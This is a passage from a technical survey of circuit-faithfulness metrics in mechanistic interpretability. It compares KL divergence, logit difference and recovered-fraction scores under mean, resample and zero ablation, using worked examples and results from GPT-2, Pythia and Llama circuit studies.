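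KL helped somewhat. When ACDC maximized logit difference, it never found the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. With KL and a threshold of 0.0575, it found nine heads, all from the known circuit but none negative. It found the negative heads at a threshold of about 0.004, where it kept 443 of 32,923 connections, including some to heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

### The same logit difference, ten times the divergence

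Suppose the model chooses among four tokens. One ablation lowers Mary's logit by 0.5 and raises John's by 0.5, as a matched counterfactual baseline might. A second makes the same changes and lowers both logits by a further 2, as a zero baseline might if the component also signals that a name should come next.

| | Mary | John | "the" | "a" | Logit difference | KL(clean ‖ ablated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
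| Clean run | 60% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 1.79 | 0 |
| Counterfactual ablation | 43.9% | 19.9% | 24.1% | 12.1% | 0.79 | 0.062 |
| Zero ablation | 13.3% | 6.0% | 53.8% | 26.9% | 0.79 | 0.660 |

Both ablations lower the logit difference by 1, but the divergence is more than ten times as large under zero ablation. We can split it into parts to see why:

KL = KL(a name or another word) + P(name) · KL(which name) + P(other) · KL(which other word)

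Here P(name) and P(other) are the clean probabilities of the two groups, 0.7 and 0.3. The term for the choice of name is 0.054 under both ablations. The term for whether a name comes next is 0.009 under the counterfactual ablation and 0.606 under zero ablation. The last term is zero because neither ablation changes the relative probabilities of "the" and "a".

Whether the extra 0.6 is a flaw depends on the question being asked. Heimersheim and Nanda list "tracking lots of variation we may not care about" as a drawback of KL, but they consider it a good metric for comparing the full output. Zhang and Nanda call it reasonable for circuit discovery, though they prefer logit difference for finding the components behind one behaviour. Someone who wants a circuit that can stand in for the model on these prompts needs to know that the ablated model has stopped predicting names. For someone asking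 how the model tells Mary from John, the extra 0.6 is noise. Reporting the three terms separately would serve both purposes.

The irrelevant part can be large in real circuits. Conmy and colleagues tested the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had built by hand. Its logit difference was 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model, and its KL divergence was 0.44. If the two names were the only tokens and the logit difference fell equally on every prompt, the divergence would be only about 0.008. So nearly all of the 0.44 must come from changes to other tokens or from uneven changes across prompts.

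### What the baseline leaves undisturbed

How much irrelevant variation KL picks up depends on the baseline. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, an activation from "The Louvre is in" replaces the one from the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The swap changes the landmark but mostly keeps the information that the text is English and states a location.

Like a matched counterfactual, zeros may remove information about which city is correct, but they may also remove information about grammar, position or which words are common. KL divergence includes all the resulting changes in the component's measured effect, whereas the logit difference between Rome and Paris excludes anything that shifts both cities' logits equally. Switching from a matched counterfactual to zeros can therefore make a component look much more important by KL, even if it contributes nothing to choosing the city.

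A corrupted prompt that closely matches the original can leave most activations unchanged. In the copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, for example, each prompt has 21 tokens, and the corrupted version changes only the last five. A token can't affect activations at earlier positions, so the first 16 positions have identical activations in both runs. Replacing a connection's activations with those from the other run therefore has no effect at those positions, while zeroing the connection would change all 21.

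Zeros do not always produce a larger divergence than corrupted activations. They did on the documentation task, where Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with logit difference as its objective and the same threshold for both baselines. Corrupted activations gave a circuit of 98 connections with a KL divergence of 0.67, while zeros gave 177 connections and a divergence of 3.35. But on a task of continuing repeated text, the circuits found with zeros generally had lower divergences. Conmy and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that zeros might do more damage to components that hurt performance. These results compare different circuits, so they don't show how the choice of baseline would change the divergence of a single circuit.

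A matched prompt also has a drawback, because KL cannot measure a component's role in anything the two prompts share. This happened in Miller and colleagues' toy model, where resampling left position information intact. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that prompt pairs take a lot of work to design and that the resulting circuit depends on their design. They instead rank components using gradients from paraphrases of the same prompt.

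### Small shifts almost disappear

The squared relationship described earlier for two tokens also holds for a full vocabulary. Let P(j) be the clean probability of token j and δ(j) the change in its logit. Substituting the softmax into the definition of KL gives

KL(clean ‖ ablated) = log Σⱼ P(j) · exp δ(j) − Σⱼ P(j) · δ(j)

If the changes are small, expanding the exponential and the logarithm leaves

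KL ≈ ½ · Var(δ)

where the variance weights each token by its clean probability. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the variance, which is correct because it doesn't change the output either. Doubling every shift multiplies the variance by four.

The table below applies the exact formula to the four-token example, moving support from Mary to John in equal steps.

| Drop in logit difference | KL(clean ‖ ablated) |
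|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.268 |
| 4 | 1.113 |
| 8 | 3.753 |

KL divergence roughly quadruples each time the logit shift doubles, until the shifts become large, and then grows more slowly. If mean ablation lowers the logit difference by 0.5 and counterfactual ablation lowers it by 4, the second effect is 8 times as large in logits but 75 times as large in KL. The milder ablation can look negligible simply because KL is flat near the clean output.

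The curve also makes a connection's score depend on what the researcher has already removed. Suppose three identical connections each contribute 0.5 to the logit difference. Removing them in turn raises the divergence by 0.015, then 0.047, then 0.084. With a threshold of 0.05, ACDC would remove the first two and keep the third. If each were removed alone from the full model, it would raise the divergence by only 0.015 and fall below the threshold, although removing all three raises it by 0.146. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing affected their results.

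### Why gradient estimates fail at the clean output

Testing connections one by one is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects with attribution patching. It takes the gradient of the metric in the clean run and multiplies it by the change in the activation:

estimated effect = (a − h(x)) · gradient of the metric at h(x)

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied this to every connection in a model, using two forward passes and one backward pass. The method cannot work with KL. If P(j) and Q(j) are the original and ablated probabilities of token j, the slope of the divergence with respect to that token's logit is Q(j) − P(j). The two probabilities are equal before any ablation, so every slope is zero. By the chain rule, the gradient is also zero for every activation inside the model.

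The estimate is therefore zero for every connection, even one whose removal would destroy the output. Changing the baseline doesn't help, because a − h(x) is still multiplied by zero. Syed and colleagues used each task's own metric instead. Those estimates still agreed only weakly with actual patching on the documentation task (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large as the true effect.

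Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made KL usable by adapting integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path between two inputs. Their method blends the token embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in m steps:

score = (a − h(x)) · (1/m) · Σₖ gradient at [corrupted + (k/m) · (clean − corrupted)]

where k runs from 1 to m. They use m = 5, so the inputs are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean. The last is the clean prompt itself, where the KL gradient is still zero, but the other four can have non-zero gradients.

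A blended input partly corrupts every connection at once, so these scores can differ from the effect of patching a single connection. Suppose corrupting one connection lowers the logit difference by 0.4, corrupting another lowers it by 0.1, and the effects add. Patched separately, their KL effects differ by a factor of about 16. At a blended input, the gradient for each connection reflects their combined shift, so their scores differ only by a factor of about 4. Integrated gradients thus restore some of the weight that mild effects lose under the squared relationship, at least when the shifts are small. A connection that pushes against the combined shift gets a negative score, and Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score so that they can keep such connections.

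In tests on six tasks in GPT-2 small, integrated gradients usually found more faithful circuits than a single gradient. On the indirect-object task with logit difference as the loss, circuits found by either gradient method plateaued at about 0.6 of the model's performance, while circuits found by actual patching exceeded 0.8. This gap did not appear when KL divergence was the loss.

On a task where the model names a category, such as "gems" for diamonds, integrated gradients with KL found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, while the single-gradient circuit recovered only about half of the performance. The circuit found by actual patching also fell short of the KL circuit. Hanna and colleagues caution that the KL circuit may have done so well because it left out important heads that lower performance. The same cancellation can hide negative heads from ACDC.

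*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found much weaker results for integrated gradients on its copying task. In the larger models, circuits found with this method recovered only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. According to the paper, ranking connections independently can select connections that don't form a working circuit. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search to reduce this problem, so the difference may come from how the connections were selected as much as from the gradients.

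### Which distribution comes first

All the KL results so far use the usual order, with the clean distribution first. Reversing the order weights each token by its ablated probability instead. The two versions are almost equal when the ablated distribution is close to the clean one, but they can differ a lot when a token has almost no probability in one of the runs.

Suppose the clean run gives Mary 90%, John 9.99% and Gary 0.01%. One ablation raises Gary to 50% and halves the other two, as might happen if a resampled activation came from a prompt about Gary. Another lowers John to 0.01% and splits the lost probability between Mary and Gary in proportion to their clean probabilities, so almost all of it goes to Mary.

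| Ablation | KL(clean ‖ ablated) | KL(ablated ‖ clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Gary rises to 50% | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| John falls to 0.01% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

With the clean run as the first argument of the KL divergence, the two ablations look about equally damaging. With the ablated run first, promoting Gary looks nearly forty times as damaging as suppressing John. If Gary's clean probability had been one in ten billion instead of one in ten thousand, the clean-first KL for promoting Gary would stay at 0.69, but the ablated-first KL would rise to 10.8.

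The usual order, KL(clean ‖ ablated), works well for measuring how much of the model's original prediction survives. The reverse order, KL(ablated ‖ clean), is better at revealing a replacement that introduced something foreign, but its size depends heavily on the probabilities the clean model assigns to tokens it would almost never produce.

### What a low KL score can support

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* applied ACDC to five Pythia models, with KL as the metric and resample ablation as the baseline. Each prompt contains a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and the model has to predict D. The table shows the circuits used to choose each model's threshold.

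| Model | Connections kept | KL from the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 32.9% | 0.24 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2% | 0.28 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.4% | 0.48 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.6% | 0.50 |

These divergences are far from zero. If the full model were certain of the right token, a KL of 0.50 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of only 61%. The KL for Pythia-1.4B is nearly 800 times the ACDC threshold. It can be this large because the threshold limits the KL added by each removal, and ACDC removed about 78,000 connections. The lower KL for Pythia-70M does not make its circuit a better explanation, since that circuit kept about a third of the model's connections and the full model often failed the task.

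The study extracted 75 circuits in all, using words of different frequencies and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits contained different connections, even when the words came from the same frequency range. Yet circuits found with common words generally worked on rare words and vice versa. In every model above 70M parameters, a core shared by most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a check, the study applied the same methods to small transformers trained to follow two different rules and detected different mechanisms.

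A low KL score therefore supports the claim that a set of connections approximately reproduces the model's output on these prompts when the other connections carry resampled activations. It does not rule out other sets that would do equally well. The paper suggests repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs, which would at least separate the stable part of the circuit from connections whose selection depends on the sample of prompts.

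## Scores rescaled between a clean and a corrupted run

A drop of 1 in the logit difference is a large effect if the clean run starts at 2 and a small one if it starts at 10. Researchers therefore often report a result as a share of the distance between two reference scores, the endpoints. For any metric m, the recovered fraction is

recovered fraction = [m(patched) − m(corrupted)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

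A patch that changes nothing in the corrupted run scores 0%, and one that restores the exact clean score gets 100%. For a circuit, m(circuit) replaces m(patched). The formula does not limit results to this range, so −20% and 140% are both possible.

### Where the scale starts

Some papers use a different zero. In their MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues start the scale from m(∅), the score of the model with every component ablated:

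[m(circuit) − m(∅)] / [m(clean) − m(∅)]

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same rescaling with mean ablation for circuits of individual neurons. The loss-recovered score for sparse autoencoders also has this form. Wang and colleagues' circuit percentage instead divides m(circuit) by m(clean), so it is zero when the model favours neither name.

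Suppose the clean logit difference is 4 and a circuit reaches 3. The table shows the score for this result from each of four starting points. The rows at −1 and +1 use the earlier assumption that a fully zeroed GPT-2 small favours John by about 1.

| Lower endpoint | Logit difference there | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run with the names' roles swapped | −4 | 87.5% |
| Fully zeroed model, Mary correct | −1 | 80% |
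| No preference | 0 | 75% |
| Fully zeroed model, John correct | +1 | 66.7% |

The circuit falls short by 1 logit in every row. Its score is 100% minus the shortfall as a percentage of the scale's length, so a lower starting point raises the score of any circuit that falls short. Wang and colleagues' 87% would become 93.5% on a scale that started at −3.56. A lower starting point also shrinks overshoot. A circuit that reached 5 would score 125% on a scale that started at 0 and 112.5% on one that started at −4.

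The corrupted run's score, which is the starting point of the scale, depends on how the prompt is corrupted. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) corrupts an indirect-object prompt by replacing the repeated name with a third one. In the original prompt, Amy and Laura get a snack and Laura gives it away. In the corrupted version, Nicholas gives it away. Nothing in the corrupted prompt favors Amy or Laura over the other, so the logit difference should be near 0. Swapping the two names' roles instead would take it to about −4.

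The same problem arises outside this task. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, removed a direction associated with refusal from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 64 harmful prompts, removing it at one layer lowered the mean log-odds of refusal from 4.9 to −4.1, and removing it at every layer lowered them to −12.6. A hypothetical circuit with log-odds of 3 would recover 78% of the first drop and 89% of the second. They call a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85%, so this one would qualify only when measured against the second drop.

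Rescaling helps if the lower endpoint matches the ablation. Suppose the components outside a circuit contribute 0.5 to a clean logit difference of 4. Mean ablation removes that contribution and leaves 3.5. Counterfactual ablation reverses it and leaves 3, which is twice as large a drop. If mean ablation is measured from 0 and counterfactual ablation from −4, the circuit scores 87.5% under both, so the factor of two disappears. If the endpoints are exchanged, the same circuit scores 93.75% under mean ablation and 75% under counterfactual ablation.

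### The curve survives

Rescaling subtracts one constant and divides by another. This removes the units, so a loss in bits and a loss in nats give the same fraction, but a nonlinear metric stays nonlinear. The table shows the two-token case with endpoints of −4 and 4. For KL(clean ‖ patched), 0% is the corrupted run's divergence and 100% is a divergence of zero.

| Patched logit difference | Recovered, logit difference | Recovered, probability | Recovered, loss | Recovered, KL |
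|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 25% | 10.5% | 47% | 48% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 83% | 84% |
| 2 | 75% | 89.5% | 97% | 98% |

All four metrics agree on the clean and corrupted runs, so the columns look more comparable than they are. For example, a patch that leaves the model with no preference between the two answers recovers half of the logit difference but 83% of the loss.

The curve can also make additive effects look like interactions. Suppose each of two patches adds 2 to the logit difference, and together they add 4. Measured by loss, each recovers 47% alone and the pair recovers 83%, so the two components seem partly redundant. Measured by probability, each recovers 10.5% alone and the pair recovers 50%, so they seem to work mainly in combination.

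The lower endpoint affects some metrics more than others. If the scale starts at 0 instead of −4, a patched logit difference of 2 scores 50% in logit difference, 79% in probability, 84% in loss and 88% in KL. The unrecovered part doubles in logit difference and probability but grows about sixfold in loss and KL, because those two metrics change steeply between −4 and 0, a range the new scale leaves out.

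Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report a case where two rescaled metrics disagree widely. They built two refusal circuits with 10,699 connections each. Measured by the refusal logits at the end of the prompt, the circuits recovered 85.6% and 71.1%. Measured by how often the model refused when it generated whole answers, they retained 88.4% and 30.2% of the gap between normal and ablated behaviour. The circuits differed by about 15 points on the first metric and 58 on the second. The second circuit clearly didn't retain 71% of the refusals, despite recovering 71.1% on the logit metric. The discrepancy isn't all due to curvature, because a generated answer depends on many tokens.

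### Small and negative denominators

A fraction is unstable when its denominator is near zero. If three prompts have clean logit differences of 4, 4 and 0.1, and a circuit reaches 3, 3 and 1 on them, Wang and colleagues' form gives 75%, 75% and 1,000%. The circuit differs from the model by about 1 logit on each prompt, but the third percentage is far larger because the model's own logit difference there is only 0.1.

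There are two ways to combine the prompts. The ratio of averages, or pooled score, divides the circuit's average by the model's average. The average of ratios computes a percentage for each prompt, then averages the percentages. In the second column below, the third prompt's clean value is −0.1 instead of 0.1, so the model narrowly gets that prompt wrong.

| Summary | Third clean value 0.1 | Third clean value −0.1 |
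|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | 86% | 89% |
| Average of ratios | 383% | −283% |
| Median ratio | 75% | 75% |
| Average miss, in logits | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A change of 0.2 logits on one prompt moves the average of ratios by more than 650 percentage points. The ratio of averages barely moves because it weights each prompt by its clean value, which gives the third prompt a weight of about 1% instead of 33%. However, this score rises even though the circuit's average miss grows slightly.

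For Wang and colleagues' form, the gap between the two summaries is

average of ratios − ratio of averages = −Cov(clean value, ratio) / average clean value

where Cov is the covariance across prompts. The average of ratios is therefore higher whenever the circuit's percentage tends to be larger on prompts where the model's own preference is weak.

When the model gets a prompt wrong, the percentage still describes how much of the model's preference the circuit reproduces, but a higher percentage no longer means better performance. If the clean logit difference is −2, a circuit at −3 scores 150% even though it favors the wrong answer more strongly than the model does, and a circuit at +1 scores −50% even though it gives the right answer. This affects about 0.7% of Wang and colleagues' prompts in GPT-2 small, and many more prompts on harder tasks.

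If the scale starts from a corrupted run, the denominator is also negative when the model scores higher on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one. Wu and Barez give examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They corrupt a prompt by replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" and keeping the options. The metric in these examples is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones.

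| Question | Clean | Corrupted | Circuit | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 215% |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 132% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −157% |

(The scores in the table are rounded, so the fractions don't follow from them exactly.)

On question 2, the model favours the right option more strongly without access to the question. The circuit does worse than the model on the clean prompt, yet it scores above 100% because the numerator and denominator are both negative. On question 1, the denominator is small and the answer is wrong. Even averaged over 152 astronomy questions, the recovered fraction fluctuated widely as the circuit grew.

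Pooling can also produce a denominator close to zero. If a model is right by 4 logits on one prompt and wrong by 3.9 on another, the two clean values add up to 0.1. Pooling works well on the indirect-object task because GPT-2 small nearly always favours the right name, usually by several logits.

### Measuring the 87% again

Miller and colleagues varied the evaluation of the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Wang and colleagues got the original score by mean-ablating whole heads outside the circuit, separately at each token position. For each template, they averaged over about seven prompts with unrelated names.

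| Change to the evaluation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Resample ablation instead of mean ablation | Lower (statistically significant for heads, not for connections) |
| Ablating connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Averaging over more prompts for mean ablation | Steadily higher |
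| Prompts that mention the repeated name first | Higher than prompts that mention the answer first |
| Taking a percentage for each prompt, then averaging | Substantially higher |

The results for resampling and for the size of the averaging set may have the same cause. A resampled activation is an average over one prompt. Averaging over n independent prompts cuts the variance of the inserted vector to 1/n of its single-prompt value, so an average over seven still contains some content specific to those seven. If this content misleads later components, the score should rise as the set grows from one prompt to seven to a hundred, which matches both findings.

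The result for connections is harder to dismiss because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections, so ablating all other connections tests their hypothesis most directly. When token positions were treated separately, the median score in this test was well above 100%. Ablating whole heads, by contrast, leaves every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including those the circuit doesn't specify. If these unspecified connections lower the logit difference on balance, removing them would raise the score.

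Miller and colleagues also found large differences between prompts under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A clean logit difference of 0.01 and a circuit logit difference of 3 would give a score of 30,000%, so we may learn little about the circuit from those outliers. The spread of the middle half is better evidence of a real mismatch because it doesn't depend on a few tiny denominators.

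They argue that scores outside 0% to 100% would have made Wang and colleagues much less confident in the circuit, and might have led them to include different connections. They recommend judging a circuit by its worst cases as well as its average. To judge the worst cases, it would be safer to measure the error on each prompt in logits than as a percentage.

### Omissions that cancel

As in the earlier example with the negative name movers, a circuit that leaves out both helpful and harmful components can still score near 100%. Suppose the omitted helpful components contribute h to the clean logit difference K and the omitted harmful ones subtract n. If mean ablation removes both contributions and the effects add, then

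score = 1 − (h − n) / K

The score depends only on the difference between h and n. With K = 4, leaving out 0.5 of helpful contribution gives 87.5%, and so does leaving out 3 of helpful and 2.5 of harmful contribution. In the second case, the omitted contributions to the two logits total 5.5 in magnitude, eleven times as much as in the first.

Errors can also cancel across prompts. If the clean logit difference is always 4, a circuit that gives 8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half has a pooled score of 100%, even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

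Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small makes an error when it favours the repeated name, and a circuit reproduces the error if it favours that name too. The scores below are recovered fractions, each measured relative to a fully ablated model with the same kind of ablation. Edge Pruning trains a mask over the model's connections, and its error figures are averages over three training runs.

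| Circuit | Score, mean | Score, resample | Score, optimal | Errors reproduced, mean | Errors reproduced, resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% | 90.6% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | 116.7% | 88.7% | 86.9% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| Integrated gradients, 6,498 connections | 98.7% | 90.5% | 98.5% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | 148.6% | 100.2% | 97.1% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

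Under mean ablation, the hand-built circuit recovers 95.6% of the logit difference and agrees with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but it reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors. Under resample ablation, its score falls by about 31 points, while the share of errors it reproduces more than doubles. Some of that increase may come from the circuit making more mistakes overall, since its agreement on the model's correct answers also fell, to 91.2%.

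The table also shows that matching the endpoint to the ablation doesn't fully remove the ablation's effect on the score. Each score's zero is matched to its ablation, yet the Edge Pruning circuit's score falls from 148.6% to 100.2% when resampled activations replace averages. Matched endpoints remove the factor of two in the idealized example because every contribution there reverses exactly and the contributions add. Rescaling can't correct for the way real components respond to the activations that the ablation inserts.

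### Leaving scores above 100% alone

The simplest response to overshoot is to report it, as Zhang and colleagues do in their table. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu also state that values above 100% indicate overshoot and that they don't clip them. Clipping the Edge Pruning circuit's 148.6% to 100% would have made one of the worst matches in the table look perfect. But an unclipped average can still hide overshoot, because 150% on one prompt and 50% on another average to 100%.

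A second test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu report

share lost = [m(clean) − m(circuit ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupted)]

If effects add, ablating a circuit removes the same fraction of the effect that the circuit recovers when it runs alone, so a gap between the two fractions points to interactions. One experiment measured how far the activations lie along a direction associated with sycophancy. The 3,000 highest-scoring connections recovered 103.0% of the effect alone, but ablating them removed only 87.3%. If the remaining connections had only contributed −3%, ablating the circuit would have removed 103%. They instead supplied 12.7% of the effect without the circuit, so leaving out connections that oppose the effect can't fully explain why the circuit recovered more than 100%.

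Arora and colleagues use a closely related check called completeness, which applies the recovered fraction to the model with only the circuit ablated, so that 0 is best. They pool the logit differences before dividing, which keeps their 40 test pairs per task from producing extreme ratios. Their circuits of about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B scored close to perfect on both faithfulness and completeness. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score alone, but completeness doesn't detect every cancellation. If a circuit omits helpful and harmful contributions of equal size and the effects add, keeping only the omitted components gives a net effect of zero, so both scores are perfect despite the omissions.

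### Two scores in place of one

Mueller and colleagues argue that "faithfulness" has served two different purposes. Some researchers want the components that improve performance on a task, while others want every component that affects it, including harmful ones. MIB therefore gives each circuit-finding method two scores. If f(k) is the recovered fraction of the circuit that keeps a share k of the model's connections, they are

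circuit performance ratio = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk

circuit–model distance = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Overshoot improves a method's performance ratio but worsens its distance. If one method scores 150% at almost every size and another scores 50%, their performance ratios are about 1.5 and 0.5, but both have a distance of about 0.5. The distance alone doesn't show which method overshoots, so it is more useful to report both scores. Mueller and colleagues leave both scores unbounded because the best and worst values are hard to know in advance for a real network.

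Using many sizes also prevents a researcher from choosing the one size at which a circuit happens to match the model. But small circuits contribute very little to the area. The benchmark measures f at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and sizes above 20% make up four fifths of the area. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the connections or fewer, and everything with 2% or more, would have a distance of only about 0.014. The values of f for small k are more useful to someone who wants a circuit small enough to read.

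Taking the absolute value doesn't stop prompts from cancelling, because in Wu and Barez's formula for the distance, f compares performance over the whole dataset. The circuit that gives 8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the other half would have f = 1 and add nothing to the distance.

### A score that can't leave the scale

Wu and Barez wanted to explain a model's answer to a single question, where there is nothing to pool. They propose normalized deviation faithfulness, which is

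1 − min(|1 − recovered fraction|, 1)

The score equals the recovered fraction when that fraction is between 0% and 100%. Above 100%, the score falls by the amount of the excess, so a recovered fraction of 125% scores the same as 75%. Fractions below 0% or above 200% score zero. The three MMLU questions in the earlier table score 0%, 68% and 0%.

No single prompt can now dominate an average, and misses in opposite directions can't cancel. The circuit that alternates between 8 and 0 correctly scores 0% when the lower endpoint is 0. However, the score doesn't show whether a circuit overshoots or falls short, and all large misses get the same score. The circuit missed the model's probability difference by 0.14 on question 1 and by 1.09 on question 3, but scored zero on both.

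The bounded score also still has a denominator. In the three-prompt example, again with a lower endpoint of 0, the scores are 75%, 75% and 0%. Their average is 50%, compared with a pooled score of 86%. The circuit missed by about 1 logit on each prompt, but its bounded score is 0% on the prompt where the model had almost no preference.

An average of zero is also hard to reach, because chance matches raise the average and bad misses can't lower it below zero. Random circuits averaged 10% to 20% on the multiple-choice tasks, so a score of 20% there may be no better than a random circuit's.

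For their main result, Wu and Barez construct ten circuits for each question, one from the question itself and nine from paraphrases, and keep the one with the highest score. On MMLU, the chosen circuits scored about 60% on average with only 1.3% of the model's connections. Choosing the best of ten circuits on the same question that provides the final score must inflate this average somewhat. As a control, they chose the best of ten random circuits on the astronomy questions. Those scores stayed near 20% until the circuits had more than 50,000 connections, so selection alone doesn't account for the 60%.

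They also tested whether the score predicts anything else. On 32 prompts where GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, they took the best- and worst-scoring of ten circuits and switched off the gender-related sparse-autoencoder features found in each. This reduced the bias by 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. A high score therefore seems to carry some information about the model's computation, at least for prompts on which the model has a strong preference.

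### Should weak preferences count less?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* makes the case for pooling by examining unfaithfulness, the absolute distance of the recovered fraction from 1, on single prompts. For one subject–verb prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 connections had an unfaithfulness of 0.27, but some larger circuits reached about 80. A small circuit can match the model on one prompt by coincidence, and adding connections can then worsen the match even if the larger circuit describes the model better overall. The paper therefore also reports a "pessimistic" version, which takes the worst value among circuits of the given size or larger.

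Extreme values usually occurred on prompts where the clean and corrupted runs differed very little. The gap between circuit and model before division also tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the huge percentages come from the small denominator. The paper calls this variance largely benign. But the smaller gap doesn't show that the circuits work well on those prompts, because even a circuit that recovered nothing would have a gap equal to the full effect, which is small there. The paper's analysis suggests that circuits of a fixed size capture less when the effect is weak, because importance is spread over more connections.

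It gives two reasons for preferring the ratio of averages. Circuit-finding algorithms usually add up each connection's importance over all prompts, so a pooled score measures what they are designed to recover. Pooling also gives a miss of a given size the same weight on every prompt, while an average of ratios gives it the most weight where the model's preference is weakest.

Pooling nearly ignores prompts on which the model's preference is weak. This seems right for studying how a model usually does a task, but many of the prompts on which it makes mistakes are likely to be of this kind. To check whether weak preferences explain why circuits fail to reproduce the model's errors, Zhang and colleagues compared correct and incorrect answers that the model had favoured by similar margins. The indirect-object circuits still reproduced fewer of the incorrect ones.

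They then added 63 pairs of heads and token positions to Wang and colleagues' circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's 225 errors, up from 14.2%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. The original circuit had left out components that regularly push GPT-2 small towards the wrong name. A score pooled over all the prompts could hardly have revealed this omission, because the model made errors on less than 1% of them.

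## Experiments that vary the metric and the ablation together

Zhang and Nanda crossed two corruptions with three metrics, but they restored single heads or a few layers at a time. To see how the metric and the ablation affect the judgement of a whole circuit, a researcher must score the same circuits in several ways. Geng and colleagues did this with every combination of three metrics and three ablations, giving each circuit nine scores.

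### Nine scores for each circuit

The experiment covers fourteen tasks. Four use pretrained language models: identifying the indirect object, completing a year with a later one, completing Python documentation, and predicting the letters of an acronym. The other ten use small models from the InterpBench benchmark, each built to contain a known mechanism. Each task's reference circuit is either the circuit that earlier researchers published or the known mechanism.

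Geng and colleagues made new circuits by removing some of a reference circuit's components and adding the same number from outside it. They swapped between one component and three quarters of the circuit, with up to 30 random versions at each level. All the circuits for a task are the same size, so none can score lower just because it keeps less of the model.

Each circuit was scored on 100 prompts by KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference (the total probability of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones). All three scores come from the same ablated runs, so they differ only in the metric.

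They then used another 100 prompts to measure held-out agreement, which is how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model when resampled activations replace everything outside the circuit. For the year task, they counted valid years instead. A score misranks two circuits if the one with lower held-out agreement gets the higher score. The misranking rate is the share of all pairs, including ties, that a score misranks. Random ranking would give a rate of 50% or slightly less.

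### The best metric depends on the ablation

These are the misranking rates for pairs of edited circuits, pooled over all fourteen tasks:

| Metric | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 3.7% | 8.3% | 33.0% |
| Logit difference | 6.1% | 7.8% | 18.6% |
| Probability difference | 5.2% | 7.8% | 24.9% |

KL has the lowest rate under resample ablation and the highest under zero ablation. Switching from resample to zero ablation multiplies KL's rate by about nine, but the rate for logit difference by only about three.

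It would be easy to conclude that logit difference is the safer metric for anyone who has to use zeros. The results for single tasks don't support that:

| Task and metric | Resample ablation | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year task, KL | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Year task, logit difference | 9.2% | 11.1% | 24.6% |
| Year task, probability difference | 2.7% | 4.7% | 29.7% |
| Indirect object, KL | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
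| Indirect object, logit difference | 2.9% | 8.3% | 78.7% |
| Indirect object, probability difference | 9.8% | 7.8% | 74.4% |

In GPT-2 small, KL divergence with zero ablation ranks pairs of circuits slightly less accurately than chance on the year task, and logit difference does much better. On the indirect-object task, logit difference with zero ablation ranks the worse circuit higher in nearly four out of five pairs, while KL divergence does so in one out of five.

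Geng and colleagues score circuits by the raw logit difference without comparing it to the full model's, so a circuit can score higher by producing a larger logit difference in favor of the right name than the full model does. This probably causes some of the misrankings, but it doesn't explain why they become so common only under zero ablation.

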